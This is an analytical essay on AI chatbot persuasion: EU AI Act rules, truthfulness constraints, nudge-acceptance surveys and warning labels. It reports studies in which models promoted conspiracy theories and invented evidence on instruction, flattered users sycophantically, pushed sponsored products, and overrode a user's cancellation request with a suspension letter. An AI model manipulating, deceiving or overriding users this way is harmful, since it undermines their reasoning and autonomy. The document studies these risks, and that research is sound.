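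The harm condition narrows the ban most. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide. The widower's chatbot might meet this condition if his dependence damages his health, but a few months of an unwanted subscription probably wouldn't. The invented child is a clear case of deception, and she could change what the user puts on the consultation form. But supporting a road charge for a bad reason is hardly a significant harm to anyone, so the article probably doesn't forbid it. The Commission wants a narrow reading, partly because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

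Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will find this too permissive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish *process harm* (undermining someone's reasoning) from *outcome harm* (such as a bad decision), and note that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. They told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only a hidden goal in another. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A ban based on outcomes will therefore miss some attempts to manipulate, while a ban on techniques will include some that have little effect.

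The article does not mention consent or let a user waive the ban. A waiver would fit badly with the ban anyway, since the harm may fall on somebody who never agreed. An explanatory passage in the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 29*) mentions explicit consent only as an example of the standards for medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, which the ban does not cover. Consent also matters indirectly. According to Inside Privacy's legal blog post *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system probably stays within lawful persuasion if it works transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and complies with the relevant laws. Asking users what they accept could therefore help a company show that it was persuading them lawfully. The widower's tick would be poor evidence, because the box he ticked did not explain what the chatbot would do.

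### A rule to tell the truth

Developers can also build a limit into the system. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested one of the simplest limits, an instruction to be truthful. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

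| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. This reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and made no detectable difference to its power to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed. In these conversations, it often began arguing against the theory as it presented the facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only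 64% of the standard version's.

Nobody had to ask the participants which influences they accepted, and their answers might not have protected them. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the AI that debunked them, and rated its arguments as stronger. Someone who set limits based on what felt helpful could easily have blocked the AI that debunked the theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the effect on belief, but people outside an experiment may never have one.

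A truthfulness rule leaves a lot of room for manipulation. The rise of 4.6 points came largely from true facts that the model selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion, a tactic Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. The rule also wouldn't stop a chatbot from using guilt. The companion chatbot could truthfully tell the widower that he will have nobody to talk to in the evenings. Nor can the rule settle most of the argument about the driving charge. It would stop the chatbot from inventing figures for shop takings, but it can't determine how much lost trade a child's health is worth. When the facts are in dispute, someone has to decide what counts as true, which gives that person some power over the debate.

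An operator who wants to mislead people won't write the instruction, so the limit would have to be part of the model. In the fourth experiment, researchers allowed four of the most advanced models at the time to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it or refused, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. A developer can evidently make a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four developers had not.

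### The charge of paternalism

Critics can say that fixed limits treat adults as if they could not look after their own minds. Sarah Skwire made a version of this complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggested that they call certain practices manipulative because consumers respond with choices the two economists consider irrational. If so, "manipulation" is a polite way for experts to dismiss decisions they would not have made themselves.

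The objection is serious for any rule that works backwards from choices to methods, but a rule about methods alone can avoid it. A ban on inventing children applies whether a chatbot supports or opposes the driving charge, and the user is free to reach any conclusion for any reason. The ban restricts what the company's product may do to her, and she can still read whatever novels and pamphlets she wants. Only people who want to be deceived, like the runner, lose something, and an exception for specific requests would cover most of them.

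By this standard a truthfulness rule is hardly paternalistic, but a general ban on emotional appeals is, because it would take the child's story away from the man who understands a policy better when he can picture the people it affects. The EU's harm condition is somewhere in between. It keeps officials out of trivial cases but requires them to judge what is bad for people, which is a more paternalistic question than whether a chatbot lied.

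### Why the public might decide together

The first argument for public rules is that a chatbot can affect people who have never used it. The user fills in the consultation form, the council counts the answers, and her neighbours then pay the charge or breathe the air. If a chatbot changes enough answers, it changes the result for her neighbours too. The same can happen to a whole country in an election. Akbulut and colleagues give a related warning that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

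Personal settings can't solve this problem. A user who refuses all persuasion in order to protect public debate is like a driver who leaves her car at home to reduce pollution. She loses the convenience, and the air stays about as dirty. This is why cities set common rules for traffic, and supporters of public limits want to treat persuasion the same way. They argue that everyone should have an equal say in the rules because everyone has to live with the results. On this view, the decision shouldn't be left to the companies that sell the chatbots or to philosophers with a theory of manipulation.

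Supporters want people to deliberate first because a quick vote would record opinions that many voters have never examined. The user had no view about ticked boxes until somebody showed her one. In a discussion she would meet people whom a rule affects differently, such as the widower or the man who likes moving stories, and might change her mind about what is fair to them. One method is a *deliberative poll*, which surveys a representative sample before and after balanced briefings, group discussion and questions to experts.

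People can't simply take the rules from existing ideals of public debate. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that in a deliberative democracy, persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Among citizens, this rules out a politician who fakes tears. But it would also bar a chatbot that feels nothing from telling any moving story, even a true one. People would have to decide whether the condition should apply to the company behind the chatbot instead, or whether it makes sense for machines at all.

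The argument also depends on how far influence spreads from person to person. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI promoted the theory, no model produced a statistically significant increase. People were apparently more careful about what they passed on than about what they believed. This is somewhat reassuring about public debate, but less so about elections, because people vote on what they privately think.

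The main objection to letting the public set limits is that it gives a majority power over private minds. If 60% of the public dislike moving stories, it isn't obvious why the other 40% should never hear one from their own chatbots. A majority could also choose rules that hamper its opponents. Supporters can reply that the rules would bind companies and leave citizens free to think and ask what they like. The public could also limit its rules to unrequested persuasion on questions that will go to a vote, and insist that every rule apply equally to both sides.

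These restrictions make the proposal much more reasonable, but not neutral. A ban on moving stories would apply equally to supporters and opponents of the driving charge, but it would hurt the supporters more, because a sick child makes a more moving story than a small drop in sales at 200 shops. To stop a majority from exploiting such differences, a society would need some rights that no vote can remove, and those rights would be fixed limits.

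Public rules would also still depend on asking people what they accept. If rewording a question can change a user's answer in a settings menu, it may also change citizens' answers in a deliberation, which would give whoever writes the questions a good deal of power over the rules.

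## Do the answers hold when the question changes? Evidence from nudge surveys

For more than a decade, researchers have been asking people which nudges they accept, mostly nudges by governments. Their work gives a good idea of what the answers depend on.

### What people approve and reject

*Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) reports a September 2015 survey of about 1,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy, and about 2,000 in the UK. Each screen showed one policy and the question "Do you approve or disapprove of the following hypothetical policy?" In one item, the government "assumes, on tax returns, that people want to donate 50 EUR" to a good cause such as the Red Cross, unless they opt out. In another, cinemas would have to show "advertisements that go by so quickly that people are not consciously aware of them", to discourage smoking and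 overeating. The items named no politician or party and gave no costs or evidence of success.

Majorities generally backed 12 of the 15 policies and opposed the other three. The table shows approval rates for six of them, with the three unpopular ones at the bottom.

| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to help parents choose healthier food for children | 89 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
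| Power companies must enrol customers in green energy, with an opt-out | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 |
| Cinemas must show open messages against smoking and overeating | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 |
| Cinemas must show subliminal messages against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 |
| Airlines must add a carbon charge of about €10, with an opt-out | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 |
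| Tax returns assume a €50 donation, with an opt-out | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 |

The split between 12 popular policies and three unpopular ones has some exceptions. Approval of the popular policies fell below half in seven of 72 national results, six of them in Hungary and Denmark. In Italy, 54% approved of the subliminal messages, one of the three unpopular policies.

Individuals also varied a lot. In *Which Europeans like nudges?*, Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues (2017) used the same surveys to calculate that the average person approved of 9.6 of the 15 policies, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Someone who likes most nudges may still reject five of them, so a single "allow nudges" switch would misrepresent nearly everyone.

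In late 2016, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber put the same 15 items to about 1,000 people in each of eight more countries (*A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, 2017). They again found strong majority support, except in Japan, where approval was much lower. Strong majorities in China and South Korea even approved of the default donation and the default carbon charge. Majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved of subliminal messages. Sunstein and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it, though they suggest people may have thought the goals important enough to justify the method.

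The researchers also could not rule out that some Chinese respondents, despite being promised anonymity, approved because they thought it safer. A person can give the same answer every time because she thinks someone wants it. A user who suspects that a chatbot's owner reads her settings might do this too.

### What the rejected nudges have in common

Reisch and Sunstein explain the three European rejections with two principles. The donation and the carbon charge take people's money unless they object, and most Europeans seem to think nobody should take their money without explicit consent. The subliminal messages are clearly manipulative because they influence people who cannot notice them.

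All three policies take advantage of people's inattention. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the green energy default also relies on customers not bothering to switch, and majorities in all six countries approved of it. One difference is that the green energy item did not mention a price. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber expect that approval would fall if people learned that green electricity cost more. Many of these people therefore have no general answer to "Do you accept defaults?", because they accept one default and reject another that works in the same way.

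The two cinema policies allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same aim and setting but differ in whether the audience can notice the message. Making the message subliminal lowered approval by 26 percentage points in France, 23 in Italy and 18 in the UK. It lowered approval by only 3 points in Hungary and 10 in Denmark, where most people rejected even the open messages. Most Danes who rejected the subliminal version therefore cannot have been objecting only to the secrecy.

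People often judge a nudge by what it is for. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019), in *Trusting Nudges?*, found signs of this in surveys in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the US. Smokers tended to disapprove of campaigns against smoking, and people who ate meat often tended to disapprove of a meat-free day in public canteens. On the whole, smokers did not want anyone to nudge them away from smoking, though one might have expected some to welcome help with quitting, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would.

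### Overt and covert nudges

The surveys compare whole policies, which differ in many ways at once. Experiments can, at least in principle, change one feature and keep the rest the same.

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, recruited 2,775 people in the US and Canada and gave each person one short story. In most versions, the reader had two job offers that differed only in that one company ran a programme to help staff make better decisions. Some people read that the company had moved crisps and chocolate to a less convenient part of the cafeteria, which would steer staff without conscious thought. Others read that the cafeteria displayed the nutritional content of all its food, which would lead staff to think about their choice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how the programme affected their chances of taking that job.

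People liked the overt programme better in the scenarios about eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but not in the fifth, about productivity at work. The difference was modest in the eating scenario, where the nutrition labels had an average rating of 6.8 and the rearranged food 6.3. Both ratings are above the middle of the scale, so the covert programme also made the job more attractive.

The result is weakened by leaving out everyone who disagreed with the researchers about how the programme worked. Half of the people who read a covert description thought the programme worked more through conscious than subconscious thought, although they had read the opposite. When Felsen and colleagues included everyone, the preference for overt programmes held in only three scenarios, and the difference for eating was no longer distinguishable from chance.

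Leaving these people out may also have exaggerated the preference. Among those who read about the rearranged cafeteria, people who believed it relied more on conscious thought tended to like it more, so excluding them removes some of the programme's supporters from the covert group. People may also decide whether they like a programme first and then describe it accordingly. If so, a user who says she accepts "open" influence and refuses "hidden" influence may partly be using those words to mean methods she likes and methods she dislikes.

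Some of the pairs differed in more than awareness. The covert exercise programme slowed down the lift so that the stairs would be faster, which is annoying whether or not anyone notices. The investing pair is closer to the choice between figures and moving stories, although neither version told a story about a person. Staff saw their future savings either in a detailed table or as pictures of tropical beaches, which stood for the leisure they could afford. People clearly preferred the table, a preference similar to that of someone who asks a chatbot for figures instead of stories.

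### One at a time or side by side

*Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?* (Davidai and Shafir, 2018) compared how people judge a nudge on its own and next to an alternative. When people compared policies side by side, they strongly preferred traditional ones, such as information campaigns, to nudges that work without deliberation. When they judged each policy separately, this preference was much weaker, and they thought the nudges less paternalistic. They were willing to endorse nudges even in side-by-side comparisons when they were told how effective each policy was.

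Felsen and colleagues had tried something similar with 155 new participants, who chose between a company with the rearranged cafeteria and a company with the nutrition labels. People leaned towards the labels by about half a point on the nine-point scale, almost exactly the same as the gap between the groups who had seen only one version. Showing the two options together made little difference here, perhaps because both descriptions said that studies had shown the programme to work. The result is weak evidence against Davidai and Shafir because it comes from a single scenario and a small sample.

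The difference between the procedures matters for software design. A user who sees "show me both sides" next to "choose a default for me" on a settings page may well refuse the default. The same user may say yes when a chatbot asks during a task, "Shall I fill in the likely answers for you?", without showing an alternative. A company that wanted permission to use defaults would prefer the second procedure.

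Neither procedure is obviously right. Comparing options can draw attention to a difference that would hardly matter to her in practice, but it can also remind her of an alternative she would have wanted. If her answers differ, the designers could show her both and ask which she wants to keep. If they ask in only one way, they won't find out about the conflict.

Sunstein summed up the general preference for reflective nudges in the title of a 2016 article, *People prefer System 2 nudges (kind of)*. System 1 and System 2 are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He added "kind of" partly because majorities often approve of both types of nudge, so the preference is only relative, and partly because the preference shifts with what people know. Loibl and colleagues cite Sunstein's finding that approval of System 1 nudges tends to rise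 once people learn how the nudges work. Whether a nudge still works after such an explanation is a separate question that bears on informed consent.

### An example that changes the answer

The clearest evidence that answers can depend on something irrelevant comes from Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*. In their first experiment, 462 American adults read neutrally worded descriptions of five types of nudge, such as telling people what others in their situation do. The researchers illustrated each type with a randomly chosen example. Some participants read that the government could use the technique to get more high earners to claim tax breaks, and others read that it could get more poor people to claim food assistance.

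The researchers then told participants to put the example aside and rate the technique as a general approach to policy, including how far they supported it and how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The example still affected their ratings. Liberals thought better of a technique when it came with a liberal example, and conservatives did the reverse. The choice of example moved the rating by about 0.62 standard deviations among people who called themselves very liberal, and by 0.26 among those who were very conservative.

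In the second experiment, 355 adults all read about one law, which encouraged companies to enrol staff automatically in a pension plan but let them opt out. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced the law and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. The name of the administration shifted the answers of very liberal participants by about half a standard deviation and those of very conservative participants by slightly more in the opposite direction, although the combined result was only just statistically significant.

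Experience in government did not seem to reduce the effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues ran a version with 107 senior state and local officials, and the estimated effects at the political extremes were 0.73 and 0.85 standard deviations. The estimates were larger in a sample of 48 mayors, but with so few people the result could easily be due to chance.

When the researchers left out the examples and the administrations, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally, and mostly favourably. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore recommend that officials remove political cues where they can, or give examples from both sides. Removing the cues makes it harder to treat the answers as binding. People may answer more calmly when a question has no example, but the technique always has a purpose when it is actually used on them. The user might agree to defaults in the abstract and be angry when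 she finds "support" already ticked on the form about the driving charge.

She would learn more from examples on both sides. A settings page could show her the story of the child with asthma alongside one about a shopkeeper who fears the charge will ruin him. If she accepts one and rejects the other, she probably has a view about the charge but has not yet formed one about moving stories. If she rejects both, she is much more likely to want a rule against stories.

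Some people object to the technique itself. In the first experiment, participants with libertarian views rated all the nudges lower even when there was no example to react to, though this effect was only about a third as large as the political bias. According to Reisch and Sunstein, *American attitudes toward nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) found broad support for nudges, but more opposition among individualistic people and those prone to reactance, a tendency to resist being steered. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein studied people who object to a nudge even though they share its aim. Such a person would resent the ticked box even if it matched the answer she was about to give. A setting that forbids a technique suits her well because her objection doesn't depend on who uses the technique or why, but it is much less suitable for the larger group, who care mainly about purpose.

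### When it is reasonable to change the answer

A change of answer should count as a sign of unreliability only if the person would not defend it after seeing both questions. A patient who accepts an injection from a nurse but refuses the same injection from a stranger on a train, for example, has a stable view about injections.

Purpose usually passes this test. Someone who accepts a default for green energy and rejects one for donations can explain the difference by saying that the second takes her money. Participants in Tannenbaum's first experiment could not justify a difference this way, because the researchers had asked about the technique in general and told them to ignore the example. Most of them would probably be embarrassed to learn that a different example would have changed their answer. Their partial defence is that they did not know the researchers had picked the example at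 random, so they could reasonably have taken it as a hint about how governments tend to use the technique, though it was poor evidence of that.

The source of an influence can matter for good reasons too. Reisch and Sunstein cite research on health nudges in which approval was higher when experts were behind the nudge and people thought their intentions were good. *Trusting Nudges?* estimates how approval depends on trust in public institutions. An otherwise average person with the lowest trust score had about a 55% chance of approving of a policy that encouraged energy companies to enrol customers in green energy, compared with almost 95% for someone with the highest score. People who distrust an institution have reason to doubt its account of what a nudge is for. It is harder to justify changing an answer because the same policy comes from a party one happens to dislike, as in the pension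 experiment.

Answers that change when people learn how effective a nudge is are simpler to interpret. If people approve of a nudge after learning that it works better than an information campaign, their second answer is better informed, and there is no reason to average it with the first. People can still refuse an effective method, and they may refuse persuasion precisely because it is effective. Someone who wants to eat less would be reassured to learn that a chatbot's stories are unusually good at changing minds, while someone who wants to keep her political opinions would be alarmed.

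Wording and layout are different, since nobody wants their limits to depend on whether a question appeared alone or in a list. The nudge surveys are also open to this kind of influence. In most countries, Reisch and Sunstein bought space in a larger questionnaire, so British respondents also answered questions about saving and spending, and French respondents answered questions about Ukraine. They say they cannot fully exclude an effect of the earlier questions.

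### Asking the same people again

National approval rates for nudges are fairly stable. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser found that approval had changed little in Denmark, Germany and South Korea since the earlier surveys, even though South Korea had gone through great political upheaval in the meantime. However, they did not survey the same people again. If one Dane in ten switched from approving to disapproving and as many switched the other way, the national figure would stay the same.

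Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, questioned the same people repeatedly, though about allocating kidneys rather than about influence. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and any violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order and position of the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

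For each repeated pair, the researchers took the patient a person chose most often and counted how often that person chose the other one. On average, this happened between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would go against their own majority about 34% of the time on average. The figure is below 50% because some sets of six tosses come up mostly heads or mostly tails by luck. So 6% is close to a firm opinion, while 20% is more than halfway to tossing a coin.

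People were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and much less consistent when the considerations were split between patients. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. Hard cases take longer, which could explain this, but the result still suggests that telling people to take their time will not be enough. Keswani and colleagues cite a similar study from 2024, with fewer than 50 participants, that also found people's moral choices were unstable.

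Some of the changes may have been improvements. Many of the more consistent participants gradually gave more weight to the one or two facts they cared about most. They could have been working out what they believed, or getting tired and taking a shortcut. Other participants kept changing the weight they gave each fact. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which changes to respect, and also need to ask people for their reasons. A chatbot should therefore give users who change a setting a chance to say why. "I was annoyed yesterday" and "I've realised that stories help me" call for different treatment, even if the setting change is the same.

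Asking for reasons has its own weakness, because people sometimes defend answers they never gave. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, psychologists in Sweden, published an experiment in which 160 people rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. A hidden sticky patch then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many of them argued for it. The researchers call this failure to notice a switch *choice blindness*. In a second experiment, they secretly altered voters' answers on issues that divided the two sides in a Swedish election, and participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

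The experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for an answer they never gave. This isn't enough to conclude that the participants had no moral or political views, because a form in one's own handwriting is normally good evidence of what one said a minute ago, and few people expect an experimenter to tamper with it. But the finding is a problem for the idea that a user's limits should expire unless she renews them. If the chatbot shows her the old settings and asks whether they still look right, she may confirm and even defend them, including any she ticked by mistake. A better test would be to ask her the questions again from scratch and only then show her where the new answers differ.

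### From a nudge to a conversation

The ticked box on the consultation form is an ordinary default, so the research on nudges applies to it fairly directly. A persuasive conversation is different because nobody can describe it fully in advance. Reisch and Sunstein could describe each policy in a sentence or two, and the people who approved of salt labels knew more or less what they would see in the shop. A chatbot writes each reply after reading the user's last message, so two users who tick the same box may get very different treatment. "The assistant may argue with you" covers both a polite objection about bus routes and an hour of argument built around whatever a user has revealed about her children.

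For this reason, the high approval figures do not carry over to AI systems. Most of the policies in the surveys also promoted popular causes, such as health, safety or clean energy. Political persuasion concerns questions on which people disagree, and Tannenbaum's experiments suggest that many users will approve of a method when it helps their own side. The surveys also asked what a government should do to everyone, whereas a chatbot setting concerns one person. Somebody might support graphic road-safety films for the public and still not want her own assistant to show her pictures of crashes.

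Answers about chatbots probably also depend on the purpose and source of the persuasion, and may do so more strongly than answers about nudges. Someone who hears that a chatbot "may use emotional appeals" has to imagine an appeal before she can answer, and what she imagines will depend on the last one she saw. It would make sense to ask her about purposes and sources as well as techniques, for example whether the chatbot may try to persuade her on behalf of an advertiser, or on a question that is about to go to a vote. Purposes and sources are also easier to describe before a conversation starts, because the company already knows who is paying for a message but doesn't know which sentence will change the user's mind.

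If preferences about influence are like the choices about kidneys, people will be most consistent about the extreme cases. Most users would probably refuse a story about an invented child every time. There are reasons for and against a true story about a real child, told by a chatbot that also gives the figures, so a user might accept it one week and refuse it the next. A system could ask about such cases more than once and, while the answers conflict, use the method only when the user requests it. A single user loses little if the chatbot sticks to figures in the meantime. Setting one rule from many people's answers is harder, because some people's errors then affect the limits for others.

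## Do people know which influences would change their minds?

A user who bans emotional stories but allows statistics is stating a preference and also predicting what would change her mind. If she wants to keep her opinion of the driving charge unless she has good reason to change it, the ban protects her only if stories would otherwise change it. She could give the same answer every time she is asked and still be wrong about whether they would.

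### Explaining one's own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic work on how badly people explain their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another experiment, memorising the word pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent, but they explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

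People can also report being influenced by something that had no effect on them. A power saw ran outside the room while some students watched a film. The noise did not change how they rated the film, but more than half of them thought it had lowered their rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own responses with a general theory about what affects people, such as that noise spoils films. Outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants.

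The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this test was unfair, because the researchers could compare groups while each participant saw only one situation. A shopper who picked the stockings on the right might have picked them anywhere on the table, in which case her denial was correct. This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, but it doesn't help a user who has to set limits, because she too hears the child's story only once and can't know what she would have thought without it.

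### Fearing the wrong method

Wrong theories about influence matter more when people act on them. In *Choose Your Poison*, Wilson, Houston and Meyers (1998) let people choose between forms of persuasion. People thought subliminal messages were more powerful than ordinary ones, so when they wanted to avoid being influenced, they tended to choose the ordinary ones, which were actually more likely to change their attitudes.

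Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had already shown in 1991 that subliminal messages can be weak. Volunteers listened for a month to commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, but the researchers had switched the labels on some tapes. Neither kind had the effect its makers promised, yet more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in whichever one the label named. Some of the Europeans who accepted open health messages in cinemas but rejected subliminal ones may have shared this exaggerated fear of them, although others may simply have disliked the secrecy.

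People also tend to think that persuasion works mainly on others. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the *third-person effect* in 1983, and a 2000 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that, on average, people expected much more influence on others than on themselves. This gap alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong, because people might be right about themselves and overestimate the influence on others. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton tested this in 2008 with conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana. One group of students rated how much they and their classmates agreed with the theories. Another group first read material promoting the theories, then gave the same ratings and also estimated how much they and their classmates would have agreed before reading it. This second group estimated their classmates' change accurately but underestimated their own.

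If users think about chatbots in the same way, they will set looser limits for themselves than they would recommend to a friend. A settings page could reduce this problem by asking users what would sway people like them before asking what would sway them personally.

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues call this belief the *illusion of invulnerability*. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), they taught students to distrust advertisements that relied on fake experts, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In the last of three experiments, they told some students that such advertisements could fool them. They had others rate an advertisement first, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had been fooled. Showing students their own mistake produced the most resistance, apparently because people who are only told that everyone is vulnerable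 can easily assume this applies to others and not to them.

### Not bothering to argue with a machine

The people in Tomaino's studies who argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI seem to have held a mistaken belief specific to chatbots. They thought a chatbot could not be persuaded, so they saw little point in arguing with it. In pilot studies, many people doubted that an AI could hold an opinion at all.

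They may have been right that the chatbot would not change its position, since the researchers had instructed it to argue against them. But they wrongly treated arguing back as useful only for changing the other side's mind. Arguing back also protects the person who does it, because it brings up reasons for her own view that the chatbot has left out.

A menu of persuasion methods wouldn't cover this, because the effect depends partly on what the user fails to do. She could ban stories, flattery and one-sided argument and still listen more passively than she would to a neighbour. A chatbot might help by asking for her best objection before it continues. The effect may also depend on the subject. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Tomaino used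 matters of opinion, where a person's own objections may matter more than they do against evidence about a specific event.

### When a warning helps

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious remedy, which is to tell people what the system does. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

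The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and their interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. People also felt just as understood and validated as they did without a warning.

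The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The effects on trust were small, and the results do not rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on people's belief that they were in the right. That is slightly more than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that these labels are a strong defence, but it does not show that they have no effect.

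A different warning worked much better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48%. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

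The warning about political persuasion reduced the AI's influence without detectably lowering people's general trust in generative AI. In the other study, trust fell but influence changed little. So a user may become wary of her chatbot without becoming harder to influence, or become more resistant while still trusting it.

The two results may differ because one warning is easier to act on than the other. Someone who knows that an argument about housing is one-sided can look for the other side. This may be harder for someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister, because she supplied the evidence herself, probably in her own favour, and would like to hear that she was right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research on human flattery in which compliments still worked on people who recognised them as insincere. They also suggest that the third-person effect could weaken a general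 warning, since readers may think it is meant for somebody else.

### Manipulation that looks like help

A user can object to an influence only if she recognises it as one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people, most of them in their early twenties. For each of 11 situations, they showed participants a neutral reply and a manipulative one, in random order, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

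| Manipulative feature | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Unrequested promotion of particular brands | 31 |
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| An overlong answer to a simple question | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |

People easily spotted replies that broke a strong social rule or had an obvious commercial motive. They more often missed flattery and padding, which resemble how chatbots normally write. Participants probably did better here than they would at home, because the interviewers asked about manipulation every time and showed a non-manipulative reply next to the manipulative one. A few people recognized the manipulative reply but liked it anyway because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

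In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 participants in a simulated investment scenario worked with an assistant that was instructed to write a cancellation letter. In one condition, the assistant drew on the earlier conversation and wrote a letter suspending the arrangement instead. Three quarters of the participants in that condition sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. Participants in that condition were no more likely than those who received ordinary help to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to persuade them. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent followed the instruction to cancel.

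Yang asked about intentions only after participants had sent the letter, so some may have noticed the change and decided that suspension was better. But a user who had banned "persuasion" would probably not have had this letter in mind. A rule requiring the assistant to point out any departure from her instructions would protect her even if she did not recognise the method.

Users also can't reliably tell whether a chatbot changed their choice by asking themselves if they are happy with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help, and more than half picked a sponsored one even when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products. The researchers then offered them a dollar to give up the book. People whom the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen without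 its persuasion. They may have found books they really liked, in which case the influence did them little harm.

### What a ban on emotional appeals would miss

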